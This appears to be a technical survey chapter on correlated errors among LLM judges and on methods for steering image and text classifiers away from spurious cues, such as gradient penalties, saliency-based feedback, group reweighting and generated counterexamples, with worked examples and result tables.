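Adding more models to a panel of judges makes little difference. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared 32 language models with large numbers of human labels on three language tasks. The whole panel estimated the spread of human opinion as accurately as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels would on the three tasks. They extrapolated that an unlimited number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A measure of how varied the errors were gave higher figures, from 4.2 to 6.5, but varied errors don't always cancel out. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one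 or two of the most accurate models with less accurate but less similar ones made the errors more varied and slightly improved the majority vote.

The same pattern appears in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors in three models' forecasts, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

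### Naming a cue and then testing it

A language model's opinion is more useful when someone can test it. In Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't determine the answer. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, for example by checking whether the second sentence contains "never". *UNMASK* then runs this code on the training data and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

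A classifier may not use every pattern in the data. For each remaining pattern, a language model edits sentences to remove it while keeping their meaning, and the program measures whether the classifier becomes less likely to give the associated label. On natural language inference, this test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One pattern multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten in the training data but failed the test for both classifiers. A person who saw only the data could easily have objected to that pattern.

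For sentiment, none of the 13 testable word patterns passed. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because most words that go with positive reviews do express approval, and replacing one with a synonym should change nothing.

The confirmed patterns also worked as a substitute for human labels in training. On a set of online comments, worst-group accuracy was 59.0% after ordinary training and 71.8% after training that balanced groups defined by the patterns. An earlier study with hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%. Unchecked patterns proposed by a language model gave 65.1%, so testing the patterns accounted for much of the gain. The patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups in the hand labels but missed "male" and "female".

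UNMASK runs an experiment on the classifier instead of predicting what people would say. It still relies on a language model to decide which patterns shouldn't matter and whether an edit has kept the meaning, though in an audit, 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct label. It can't handle cues that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as tone.

Language models do less well when they choose useful features without such tests. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, gave models the names of the features in a table and summary statistics for each one. On three classification tasks, a standard predictor had an average AUC of 0.909 with every feature, 0.878 with those chosen by Llama-3.3-70B and 0.819 with those chosen by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. With features chosen by ordinary statistical methods, it scored between 0.889 and 0.910.

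Memar and colleagues replaced the names with uninformative ones to test whether the smaller model used the meaning of the original names. The share of variation explained then fell by 0.20 on tasks that involved predicting a number, but the AUC fell by only 0.016 on classification tasks. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test data came from the same source as the training data, as in Wu and colleagues' study of deleted words, so rejecting a misleading cue would have looked like a mistake.

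Language models, too, sometimes seem to struggle to estimate precise numbers. For this reason, *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) rescales a model's importance ratings when turning them into a prior, and accounts separately for how many features matter overall.

### Mistakes that a good predictor keeps

If people make different mistakes at random, a model trained on many of their answers can average the mistakes out and be more accurate than any one person. It can't average out mistakes that most people share, because these look the same as correct answers in the training data. The workers in Kim and colleagues' experiment with captioned pictures did little better than guessing, and a perfect predictor of their answers would do no better than they did.

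A predictor can also match people's judgements for the wrong reason. The raters in Karvetski and colleagues' forecasting tournament favoured long explanations, so a program that only counted words would predict their ratings fairly well. Testing it on new ratings from the same people would not reveal the problem. Ravuru and Srivastava found similar cues in a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, where an opening that sounded like a teacher's helped to predict which answer to a maths problem was preferred.

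Finding such faults requires cases where the right verdict is known independently of what people say. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) built 130 image recognition models with planted cues of 18 kinds. Each combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when the cue is absent, so a bird model might respond fully only to birds on a beach. The models were used to test an AI agent that guesses the cue, generates pictures with and without it, and revises its guess if the scores don't differ as expected. On real models, the agent found that CLIP partly recognises teachers by their classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, partly recognises pedestrians by the crosswalk.

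Researchers could use the same 130 models to test whether people, and a predictor trained on their answers, notice the planted cues. If the predictor missed a cue, the people's answers would show whether it had copied their error or made its own. But a planted cue shows only what a model relies on, so a person would still have to decide whether a pedestrian detector should be allowed to use crosswalks.

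## How does a marked region or a yes-or-no verdict become a penalty?

Once a person has decided that a model should not rely on a cue, training can penalise that reliance, but only if there is a way to measure it. Measuring it is simple when each cue has its own parameter, as in a linear text classifier. It is much harder for a region of a picture, because a network can appear not to rely on the region by many measures while still using it.

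### Penalising words

A linear classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. Standard regularisation penalises all the squared weights equally. Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, divided the words into causal words (C), spurious words (S) and the rest (R), and gave each set its own coefficient:

penalty = (λ_C / |C|) · Σ w² over C + (λ_S / |S|) · Σ w² over S + (λ_R / |R|) · Σ w² over R

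Here |C|, |S| and |R| are the numbers of words in the sets. Two students sorted the words by asking whether replacing a word would probably change the label, as replacing "interesting" with "boring" would. Among the words with large weights in film reviews, they found 65 causal and 166 spurious. The formula divides by the size of the set, so a coefficient of 10 on the 166 spurious words comes to only 0.06 per word, and a longer list would reduce that figure further.

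Wang and colleagues tested the classifiers on reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. A review changed from positive to negative might still mention Spielberg. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Penalty | Film reviews | Edited film reviews | Kindle reviews | Edited Kindle reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all words | 84.5 | 56.7 | 85.3 | 41.2 |
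| Spurious words only | 83.8 | 63.4 | 85.7 | 54.5 |
| All words except causal ones | 84.3 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 64.1 |

The ordinary classifier did worse than guessing on edited Kindle reviews, presumably because most of the words in them still pointed to the old label. Penalising the spurious words helped, but sparing the causal words and penalising everything else helped about twice as much, probably because this also penalises misleading words that nobody had listed, so less of the weight taken off the listed ones can move to them. Removing the spurious words gave 63.3% and 51.0% on the edited reviews, no better than penalising them.

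The method also worked on law school admissions, where the students marked gender as spurious and test scores and grades as causal. Among applicants the schools had admitted, the gap between the model's predicted admission rates for men and women fell from 10.2 to 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 79.6% to 79.5%.

### Penalising a region

A pixel has no fixed meaning, since the same pixel can show a wing in one picture and a lake in the next. The person therefore has to mark each picture separately. *Right for the Right Reasons* turns the marks into a mask A, in which Aₙd is 1 if pixel d of picture n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The loss has three terms:

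loss = Σₙ −log(probability of the correct label) + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd · gₙd)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

The first term rewards right answers, and the last is the standard penalty on large parameters. In the middle term, gₙd is the input gradient, the rate at which the model's log probabilities, summed over the classes, change with pixel d. Multiplying by the mask keeps only the pixels the person marked, and squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. A picture without a mask adds nothing to this term, so people don't have to mark every picture.

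The penalty shrinks gradients in irrelevant regions but doesn't apply to those in relevant regions, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. It should often be small when the model already gives its answer a high probability. The paper uses a penalty rather than deleting the marked pixels because people's masks may be imprecise.

The paper recommends choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are of similar size, and Friedrich and colleagues repeat this advice. In the bird model from earlier, the score is 0.4 × shape + 0.6 × background, and the logistic function can convert it to a probability. A waterbird on water scores 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. The gradient for the background is −0.28, and its square is 0.077, so a λ₁ of about 4 makes the terms equal. But if the background value is the average of 10,000 pixels, each pixel's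 gradient is 10,000 times smaller. The sum of their squares is also 10,000 times smaller, so λ₁ has to be about 40,000.

The model and the objection are the same in both cases. In practice, the rule led to a coefficient of 1,000 in most of the experiments in *Right for the Right Reasons* and 0.001 in a comparison in *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025).

In one experiment, a model could classify pictures of 5 by 5 pixels either by whether the four corners had the same colour or by whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule. Penalising reliance on the corners made the model switch to the top-row rule, and at many intermediate settings it used a mixture of the two. The switch required masks on about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, but 50 masks were enough if every training step included some of them.

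The same penalty can help when nobody knows which region to mark. The procedure trains a first model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second model that is penalised for relying on them, and then repeats. An expert can then choose between models that are similarly accurate for different reasons.

### From pixels to words in a neural network

A neural network for text represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than with a single weight, and the gradient penalty can act on those numbers. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) tested this by putting "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, one of the two words appeared at random. BERT, trained in the ordinary way, got 50% of the test reviews right, the same as guessing,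 and 0.1% in the worst group. With a gradient penalty on the spurious words, worst-group accuracy rose to 64.7%, although it varied by about 20 points between runs.

Ghitu and colleagues found the spurious words with Wang and Culotta's method for predicting people's verdicts. A verdict on one word can then apply to every review containing it, without anyone marking the reviews. According to Tao and Shokri, Liu and Avci (2019) instead set a target for how much influence each word should have and trained language models to produce similar values. A target of zero discourages the model from using a word, as a mask does, while a higher target encourages the model to use it.

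### Sorting answers by their reasons

Drawing masks takes time, so it helps to know which pictures need them. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to classify people in photographs as men or women. An annotator looked at its saliency maps for 750 further photographs and judged a highlight reasonable if it showed enough of the person to answer the question and nothing unrelated, such as a bicycle. The highlight can be reasonable or not and the answer right or wrong, which gives four cases, three of which need correction.

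The annotator drew a better highlight for the 295 photographs in those three cases. The training method, GRADIA, then gives each case the loss

α · (prediction loss) + (1 − α) · (difference between the model's highlight and the drawn one)

with a separate α for each case. For a right answer with a bad highlight, Gao and colleagues suggest an α below 0.5, so that the highlight counts more than the answer. The table shows the results on 750 test photographs.

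| Case | Trained on labels only | Trained on labels and drawn highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, reasonable highlight | 306 | 518 |
| Right answer, unreasonable highlight | 310 | 104 |
| Wrong answer, reasonable highlight | 33 | 94 |
| Wrong answer, unreasonable highlight | 101 | 34 |

The number of reasonable highlights rose from 339 to 612, but the number of right answers rose only from 616 to 622. A reasonable highlight also became a weaker sign that the answer was right. Of the answers with reasonable highlights, 10% were wrong before the correction and 15% afterwards. Gao and colleagues noticed that the highlights had become smaller and sometimes no longer contained anything recognisable.

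The test data came from the same source as the training data, as in Wu and colleagues' study of deleted words, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the correction failed. The better highlights don't show that it worked either. Drawn highlights helped more clearly when training data were scarce. They raised the AUC by 7.7% with one labelled photograph of a man and one of a woman, and by 1.9% with 50 of each.

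### A yes or a no

Lee and colleagues' method, CRAYON, replaces drawing with the yes-or-no questions described earlier. They collected answers from 5,893 crowdworkers for three datasets. The region to encourage or avoid comes from the original model's saliency map.

Call the original map M and the map of the model in training M′, both scaled so that their highest value is 1. If people approved the original highlight, the picture contributes

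Σ M′ · (1 − M)

which is large when the new highlight falls outside the old one. If they rejected it, the picture contributes

Σ M′ · M

which is large when the new highlight overlaps the old one. The total loss adds α times the average of the first quantity and β times the average of the second to the prediction loss.

The second term only penalises highlighting where the rejected map had it. Suppose a picture has three regions, and people reject the original map, which gives the bird 0.2, the lake 1 and some reeds 0. The penalty is 0.2² + 1² = 1.04 if the map stays the same, 0.2 if the whole highlight moves to the bird, and 0 if it moves to the reeds. Minimising this term alone would therefore move the highlight to the reeds rather than the bird. The model has to learn where the highlight should be from the pictures with approved highlights.

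Lee and colleagues tested each term separately on Waterbirds and on a set of portraits in which hair colour was a misleading cue for smiling. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Terms used | Waterbirds | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72.3 | 83.3 |
| Approved highlights only | 67.4 | 77.5 |
| Rejected highlights only | 46.6 | 67.3 |
| Neither (more ordinary training) | 22.5 | 37.8 |

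As with the lists of words, knowing what the model should use was worth more than knowing what it should avoid.

CRAYON raised the original model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 28.35% to 72.31%. The older gradient penalty reached 53.96%, GRADIA 60.87% and a method using bounding boxes 66.36%. Those methods used exact outlines from the dataset, while CRAYON used crowdworkers' answers. Lee and colleagues think the outlines worked less well because they contain only zeros and ones, whereas a model's saliency map varies continuously.

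The improvement is large partly because the starting point was weak. After ordinary training of the same type of network on the same dataset, Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0%, and Roder and Schweighofer measured 74.9%, which is higher than CRAYON's result. Verdicts on one model can also help to correct another. Lee and colleagues used the same verdicts and maps to correct ConvNeXt, a newer network, and raised its result from 66.2% to 76.7%.

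People don't have to judge every picture. With verdicts on 500 of the 4,795 training pictures, worst-group accuracy was already about 70%.

CRAYON can also use yes-or-no verdicts without a penalty, by removing the neurons that people judge irrelevant and retraining the last layer. This gave 69.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, and adding the two penalty terms raised it to 76.0%. Removal needs no penalty coefficient, but it works well only if people judge nearly all the neurons. It also works better on tasks with two classes, because a neuron that is irrelevant to one class may be needed for another. On Backgrounds Challenge, a nine-class set of ImageNet pictures, removal raised accuracy on pictures with shuffled backgrounds only from 78.3% to 78.6%.

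The coefficients mentioned earlier, 200,000 for Waterbirds and 500 for Backgrounds Challenge, are values of β. The corresponding values of α were 10 million and 5,000. Lee and colleagues chose all four values by performance on the training data. On Waterbirds, the results were stable for α between 5 million and 50 million and for β between 2,000 and 500,000. When they combined the penalty with removing neurons, even doubling or halving α could change the results.

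These values don't follow the rule that the terms should be of similar size. If the software computes the loss as the paper prints it, an average of 0.01 for the approved highlights would add 100,000 to the loss on Waterbirds, while a model that guessed between the two kinds of bird would have a total prediction loss of about 3,300.

### When the penalty is zero but the model still uses the cue

Training can change a saliency map without changing what the model uses. *Right for Better Reasons* (2021) objects that input gradients only approximate a model's decision boundary. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) points out that a gradient describes how the model responds to very small changes around one picture, but replacing a lake with a forest is a large change.

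The bird model can show how serious this is. Let b stand for the background, with 1 for water and −1 for land, and replace 0.6 × b in the score with

0.6 × (3b − b³)/2

For b = 1 and b = −1 the new expression equals 0.6 × b, so every picture gets the same score as before. But its slope is 0.6 × (3 − 3b²)/2, which is zero at both values. The gradient penalty on the background is therefore zero for every picture, whatever the coefficient, and the waterbird in the forest still scores −0.2.

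Heo and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a flexible family of functions. Changing the misleading feature can still change the output, even if the slope for that feature is exactly zero at every training point. Keeping that change small requires a function that varies slowly in every direction. A strong penalty on all the parameters can produce such a function, but it also weakens the model's response to the bird.

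**Changing the marked region.** Their alternative is to alter the pixels in the marked region and require the model to give the right answer anyway. The loss becomes

(loss on the picture) + α · (highest loss when each marked pixel changes by at most κ)

If κ is 2, training can turn water into land in the example. The score of the waterbird on water then falls from 1.0 to −0.2, and the model is penalized for the error. If κ is 0.2, the score falls only to 0.97 and the penalty is almost zero. Whoever sets up the training has to choose κ as well as α.

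Finding the highest loss exactly is usually too hard, so Heo and colleagues approximated it by averaging the loss over random changes, following the gradient to a harmful change, or calculating a bound on the loss across all allowed changes. The bound works only for small networks.

Random changes become less effective as the marked region grows, because they average out. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has one noisy relevant feature and D irrelevant features, all exactly equal to the target. After training with random changes, the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D), where 1/K is the variance of its noise. If K is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature, 0.5 with ten and 0.01 with 1,000. The background of a photograph has many thousands of pixels, so Heo and colleagues recommend combining altered pictures with the older gradient penalty.

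Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the largest gradient within a certain distance of the picture when only the marked pixels can change. In the bird example, the gradient for the background is zero at b = 1 but 0.32 at b = 0.8. Searching within a distance of 0.2 therefore reveals the reliance on the background, although changing b by that amount hardly affects the score.

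Ghitu and colleagues compared these methods on digits and skin images with an added patch whose shade or colour matched the label in training, and on two sets of real pictures. In the first, coloured patches appear only beside harmless skin lesions. In the second, the misleading cue is the material around a plant sample. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, using the versions that calculate bounds.

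| Training | Digits | Skin images, added patch | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Altered region | 83.7 | 67.5 | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| Altered region and gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Largest gradient nearby | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

Every method, including the original gradient penalty, improved on training with labels alone, so the theoretical objection doesn't make that penalty useless. Some of the differences between methods are uncertain because the standard deviation across runs was 9 points for the last skin lesion result and 21 points for the gradient penalty's result on plants.

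The shape of the mask also matters. Ghitu and colleagues deliberately damaged masks in various ways and found that enlarging them did the most harm, because an enlarged mask covers part of what the model should use. Shrinking them had little effect. This is fairly good news for hand-drawn masks, because Zhao and colleagues found that people tend to accept highlights that extend well beyond the object, and outlining the object too broadly makes the mask of the irrelevant region too small.

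None of these methods deals with a cue that nobody has marked, and Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may start relying on such a cue instead.

### Teaching the right reason

A model can also avoid the penalty by responding less to everything. On the skin lesions, the gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy but lowered the average across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patches.

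Tao and Shokri argue that penalising wrong reasons does not in general teach a model the right ones. They add that the gradients of the two loss terms can point in opposite directions, so that the updates partly cancel out. In their method, the person marks a region that is sufficient to justify the label, and training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the whole network on the labels in the ordinary way.
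2. Blank out everything except the marked region and record the features that the network extracts from what is left. Then adjust one added layer so that the features from the full picture become more like these.

In one test, Tao and Shokri trained the networks to tell simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from cats, which had round ones. The marks showed the tip of the triangle or part of the curve. To see whether the networks had learned this difference, they removed the bodies and tested the networks on the bare triangles and circles. With 50 training drawings, accuracy was 58.7% with labels alone, 61.6% with the gradient penalty and 77.2% with their method. With 1,000 drawings, the figures were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%. The advantage at 1,000 drawings disappeared when nine out of ten drawings were of one class.

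Training with marked regions on the same 50 drawings also led to more consistent models. Two models trained this way gave the same answer 93% of the time, compared with 56% for two models trained on labels alone.

The experiments used small networks and mostly artificial pictures. The only photographs were of two bird species that differ in beak size. The method also doesn't stop a model from using other features, as Tao and Shokri acknowledge.

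They think pointing out a right reason is much easier than listing every possible mistake, whereas Friedrich and colleagues think the wrong reason is generally easier to know. Each view can be right for some tasks. An expert can point to a beak. Few people could mark everything that makes a skin lesion look dangerous, but anyone can see a coloured patch beside it. When people can supply the right reason, the evidence favours using it, since positive information also proved more valuable in the tests of word lists and of CRAYON.

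### A test on gender classification in 2026

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, applied the gradient penalty to 1,830 photographs, half of men and half of women. They simulated the user's feedback with existing outlines of the people, treating everything outside the outlines as irrelevant. They also tested CAIPI, which adds copies of pictures with altered backgrounds to the training data, both alone and combined with the gradient penalty.

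The uncorrected network was right on 74.6% of the test photographs, and 74% of its total saliency fell on the background. The gradient penalty reduced the background's share to 64–69%, but it also reduced accuracy to 68.4–72.4%. The best combination with CAIPI kept accuracy at 74.9% and reduced the background's share to 54%.

Satriani and colleagues also report that errors became more evenly divided between men and women in most runs. This is very weak evidence because there were only 257 test photographs. The uncorrected network made about 65 errors, roughly 35 on women and 30 on men, so a change of two or three photographs would have balanced them. The outlines included clothing, so the networks could still rely on it. The test photographs again came from the same source as the training photographs, so they did not test cases where the background is misleading.

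### Choosing the coefficient

Researchers usually choose a coefficient by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. This works badly for a penalty on a misleading cue, because the cue still predicts the label in held-out data from the same source. On Waterbirds, a corrected model that got 93% right in every group would score lower than Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary model, which averaged 97.3%, despite doing far better on the worst group.

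In Wang and colleagues' experiments, changing the coefficients barely affected accuracy on ordinary film reviews, but accuracy on the edited reviews rose with the penalty on spurious words and fell with the penalty on causal words. The ordinary reviews were therefore almost no help in choosing the best setting.

Making the two loss terms similar in size requires no special data, but it sets the penalty's scale only roughly. The balance also changes during training, because the prediction loss approaches zero as the network fits the training pictures. Choosing the coefficient that gives the best-looking saliency maps is riskier, since the penalty acts on those maps directly. Gao and colleagues found that an automatic score for maps could disagree with people. One method they tested raised the overlap between highlights and hand-drawn regions from 0.19 to 0.29, but people judged only 6% of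 its highlights reasonable, down from 23%.

The choice is easier when a wide range of values works. On Waterbirds, CRAYON's β could vary by a factor of 250 without much effect. But Lee and colleagues could establish this only because Waterbirds has test pictures of each kind of bird on each kind of background. The suitable values were also very different on Backgrounds Challenge.

The most reliable solution is to collect or make examples in which the cue is misleading, as Wang and colleagues did by editing 500 Kindle reviews by hand for testing. Measuring an accuracy of about 72% to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes roughly 310 examples. Someone who has that many could also train on them. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, including the 240 exceptions in the Waterbirds training set more than doubled worst-group accuracy without any penalty on the background.

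## How does a described failure become weights on training examples?

A penalty requires some measure of how much the model relies on a cue. Example weights avoid that problem by making some pictures count more than others, until relying on the cue no longer lowers the loss. The arithmetic is short once someone has sorted the pictures into groups. To make K groups count equally in a set of N pictures, each picture in a group of size n gets the weight

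w = N / (K · n)

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give the same formula without N, which makes the weights sum to one. With N, the average weight is 1. For Waterbirds, this gives:

| Group | Pictures | Weight | Share of total weight before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 1.2% | 25% |
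| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 22.0% | 25% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 73.0% | 25% |

A classifier that uses only the background is now right on half the total weight, no better than guessing. Equalising the two kinds of bird would not achieve this, because 95% of the waterbirds would still be on water.

Weighting reduces the effective size of the training set, because a quarter of the loss now depends on 56 pictures. A common formula for effective size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives about 650, so the 4,795 weighted pictures are roughly as informative as 650 equally weighted ones.

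Upsampling and subsetting can equalise groups without changing the loss. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods for classes, and they also work for groups. Upsampling draws pictures from the rare groups more often, which on average has the same effect as giving them more weight. Subsetting discards pictures until every group is the same size as the smallest, which would leave 224 pictures in Waterbirds.

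The weights can also change during training. In the worst-group training that Sagawa and colleagues introduced, each group's weight is multiplied at every step by

exp(ν × the group's current loss)

and the software then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 2.0 and 0.5, and ν is 0.1. The first group's share rises to 54% after one step and would reach 82% after ten if the losses stayed the same. Nobody has to decide how much a group should count, although someone still has to choose ν.

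All of these methods require a group label for each picture. The remark "it is going by the water" doesn't provide those labels. Someone has to check thousands of pictures for water and decide whether a puddle counts.

### Sorting pictures with a phrase

Clarify, a system that Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, built for image classifiers, uses a second model to do the sorting. It works as follows:

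1. The user looks at pictures of one class, with those the classifier got right on one side and those it got wrong on the other.
2. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it", for example with "forest".
3. CLIP, the model that matches images to text, converts the phrase and each picture into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are.
4. A threshold on this similarity decides which pictures match the phrase. The user can set it, or the software can choose the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones.
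5. The same phrase and threshold divide the training pictures of that class into two subsets.
6. The software retrains the classifier's last layer to minimise whichever subset's average loss is higher.

To help the user choose a phrase, the screen shows an error score, which is twice the amount by which the phrase beats guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. If "forest" matches 80% of the misclassified pictures and doesn't match 70% of the others, its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 75%, so its score is 2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.5.

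The last step is a simple form of worst-group training. The user's phrase divides the pictures into two subsets, and at each moment the pictures in the subset with the higher loss share all the weight. When that subset improves enough that the other has the higher loss, the weight shifts to the other.

Lee, Lam and colleagues recruited 26 people who had some programming experience but did not necessarily know anything about machine learning. The participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare in the dataset. The table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for the same type of network.

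| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4 | 31.1 |
| Classes equalised | 48.6 | 65.8 |
| Clarify, average of each user's best phrase | 69.8 | 83.6 |
| Clarify, phrases by one of the researchers | 75.7 | 89.1 |
| Worst-group training with the true groups | 81.3 | 89.2 |

On CelebA, about two thirds of the improvement over ordinary training comes from equalising the classes, which requires no human judgement. On Waterbirds, the average user's best phrase added 6 points to worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%.

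The averages also make Clarify look better because they include only each user's best phrase, as measured by worst-group accuracy. Choosing that phrase requires the group labels that Clarify is meant to replace. Without them, a practitioner would have to rely on the error score, which often ranks a different phrase first. On CelebA, "men" had the best error score for eight people but gave the best worst-group accuracy for only two. For other people, the best phrase was "pink", "smiles" or "glasses", which have no obvious connection with the shortage of blond men. Some of these phrases may have scored best by chance.

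The researchers then used Clarify themselves on ImageNet and described 31 cues. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Average accuracy on the pictures where these cues were misleading rose from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. They wrote their descriptions after looking at errors on the validation pictures and measured the improvement on pictures from the same set. Any retrained model would probably get some of its predecessor's errors right, so the descriptions may not account for the whole gain. However, when they used keywords from an automatic method instead, accuracy on the corresponding pictures fell slightly, from 45.2% to 44.3%.

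Clarify can handle only failures that can be described in a short phrase and that CLIP can recognise. Lee, Lam and colleagues note that CLIP has limited coverage of specialised subjects such as medical imaging. Some users also struggled to find anything subtler than a large object in the picture.

### Adding examples instead of weighting them

If the training set contains no exceptions to the misleading cue, someone has to make or find them. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, make them by altering existing examples. In their method, CAIPI, a person looks at an explanation of a correct prediction and marks any part that should not have mattered. The software then makes several copies of the example, changing that part but keeping the label.

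For a waterbird on a lake, the copies might show the same bird on random backgrounds. If the model has to give all of them the same answer, that answer can't depend on the background. Teso and Kersting also suggest taking the marked part from another example of the same class, but this would do little on Waterbirds, where most other waterbirds are also on water.

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on small pictures of clothing with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade matched the label in training but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without corrections got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one copy of each training picture with a random patch raised this to 82%, and more copies raised it above the gradient penalty's 85%. The corrections were simulated, always right, and covered every training picture. They suggest giving the copies less weight when real people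 may be mistaken, but they don't say how much less.

The same copies can affect some models much more than others. Teso and Kersting repeated the test with 5 by 5 pictures in which a corner rule and a top-row rule both fit every label. The copies had little effect on a linear classifier with a penalty on squared parameters, which could keep using both rules at once, but they clearly steered a classifier whose penalty favours using few features.

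CAIPI's corrections apply when the model is right for the wrong reason. LIMEADE, from Lee, Downey and colleagues, also lets a person explain why an answer was wrong. It finds unlabelled examples that contain the feature the person judged, labels them according to the verdict, and adds them to the training data. It doesn't calculate corrected parameters from the corrected explanation because many models fit the same explanation.

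A reader might ask for more papers about "BERT", which is a model in language research but can refer to a gene in biology. The reader has not specified how broadly the request applies, so LIMEADE gives more weight to added examples that are close to the paper the reader was judging.

Lee, Downey and colleagues tested whether this is better than labelling more data by training classifiers for 20 kinds of object, starting with one picture that showed the object and one that did not. Labelling two more pictures raised accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points, while using simulated advice about those two pictures raised it by 9.3. When they repeated the test with ten pictures, labels added 0.9 points and advice added 0.6. They had also chosen the strength of the advice using 800 labelled pictures of each kind, and someone with that many labels could train on them directly.

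The method also had mixed results in a recommender for research papers. All 21 people in a user study felt more in control when they could rate topics as well as papers, but in blind ratings they liked the recommendations no better. Topic ratings did help in a separate analysis of 30 users' histories. Rankings based on two rated papers plus the user's topic ratings scored 0.899 out of 1, about the same as rankings based on five rated papers alone (0.901). Users had rated 4.4 topics on average, so those ratings helped about as much as rating three more papers.

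Each topic rating had the same weight as one rated paper. Four people in the user study said this made the topic ratings too powerful, and the researchers later reduced their weight.

### Judging generated counterexamples

Both of these methods start from an explanation. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), the person judges pictures instead. An image generator alters a training picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, who may be a person, compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label, and the classifier is retrained.

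For example, the generator may turn a picture of a blonde woman into one of a blond man, and the classifier may change its answer to "not blond". The teacher can see that the hair is still blond, and doesn't have to mention gender or know in advance that it is a misleading cue.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, across the four groups. "Best other method" is the highest score among the five alternatives that Bender and colleagues tested, including worst-group training.

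| Task | Misleading cue | Uncorrected | Best other method | Judged counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

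The method still worked when the training set contained no exceptions. But nearly all of these results came from an artificial teacher, a network trained on data without the misleading correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty classifier. The only test with a human teacher used the bright squares and a weaker correlation. That teacher also improved the classifier. A teacher who answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so careless verdicts can do serious harm.

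The image generator matters as much as the teacher. Accuracy on the tissue samples was 78.7% with the generator that Bender and colleagues chose, but stayed at 55.3% or fell to about 50% with three others.

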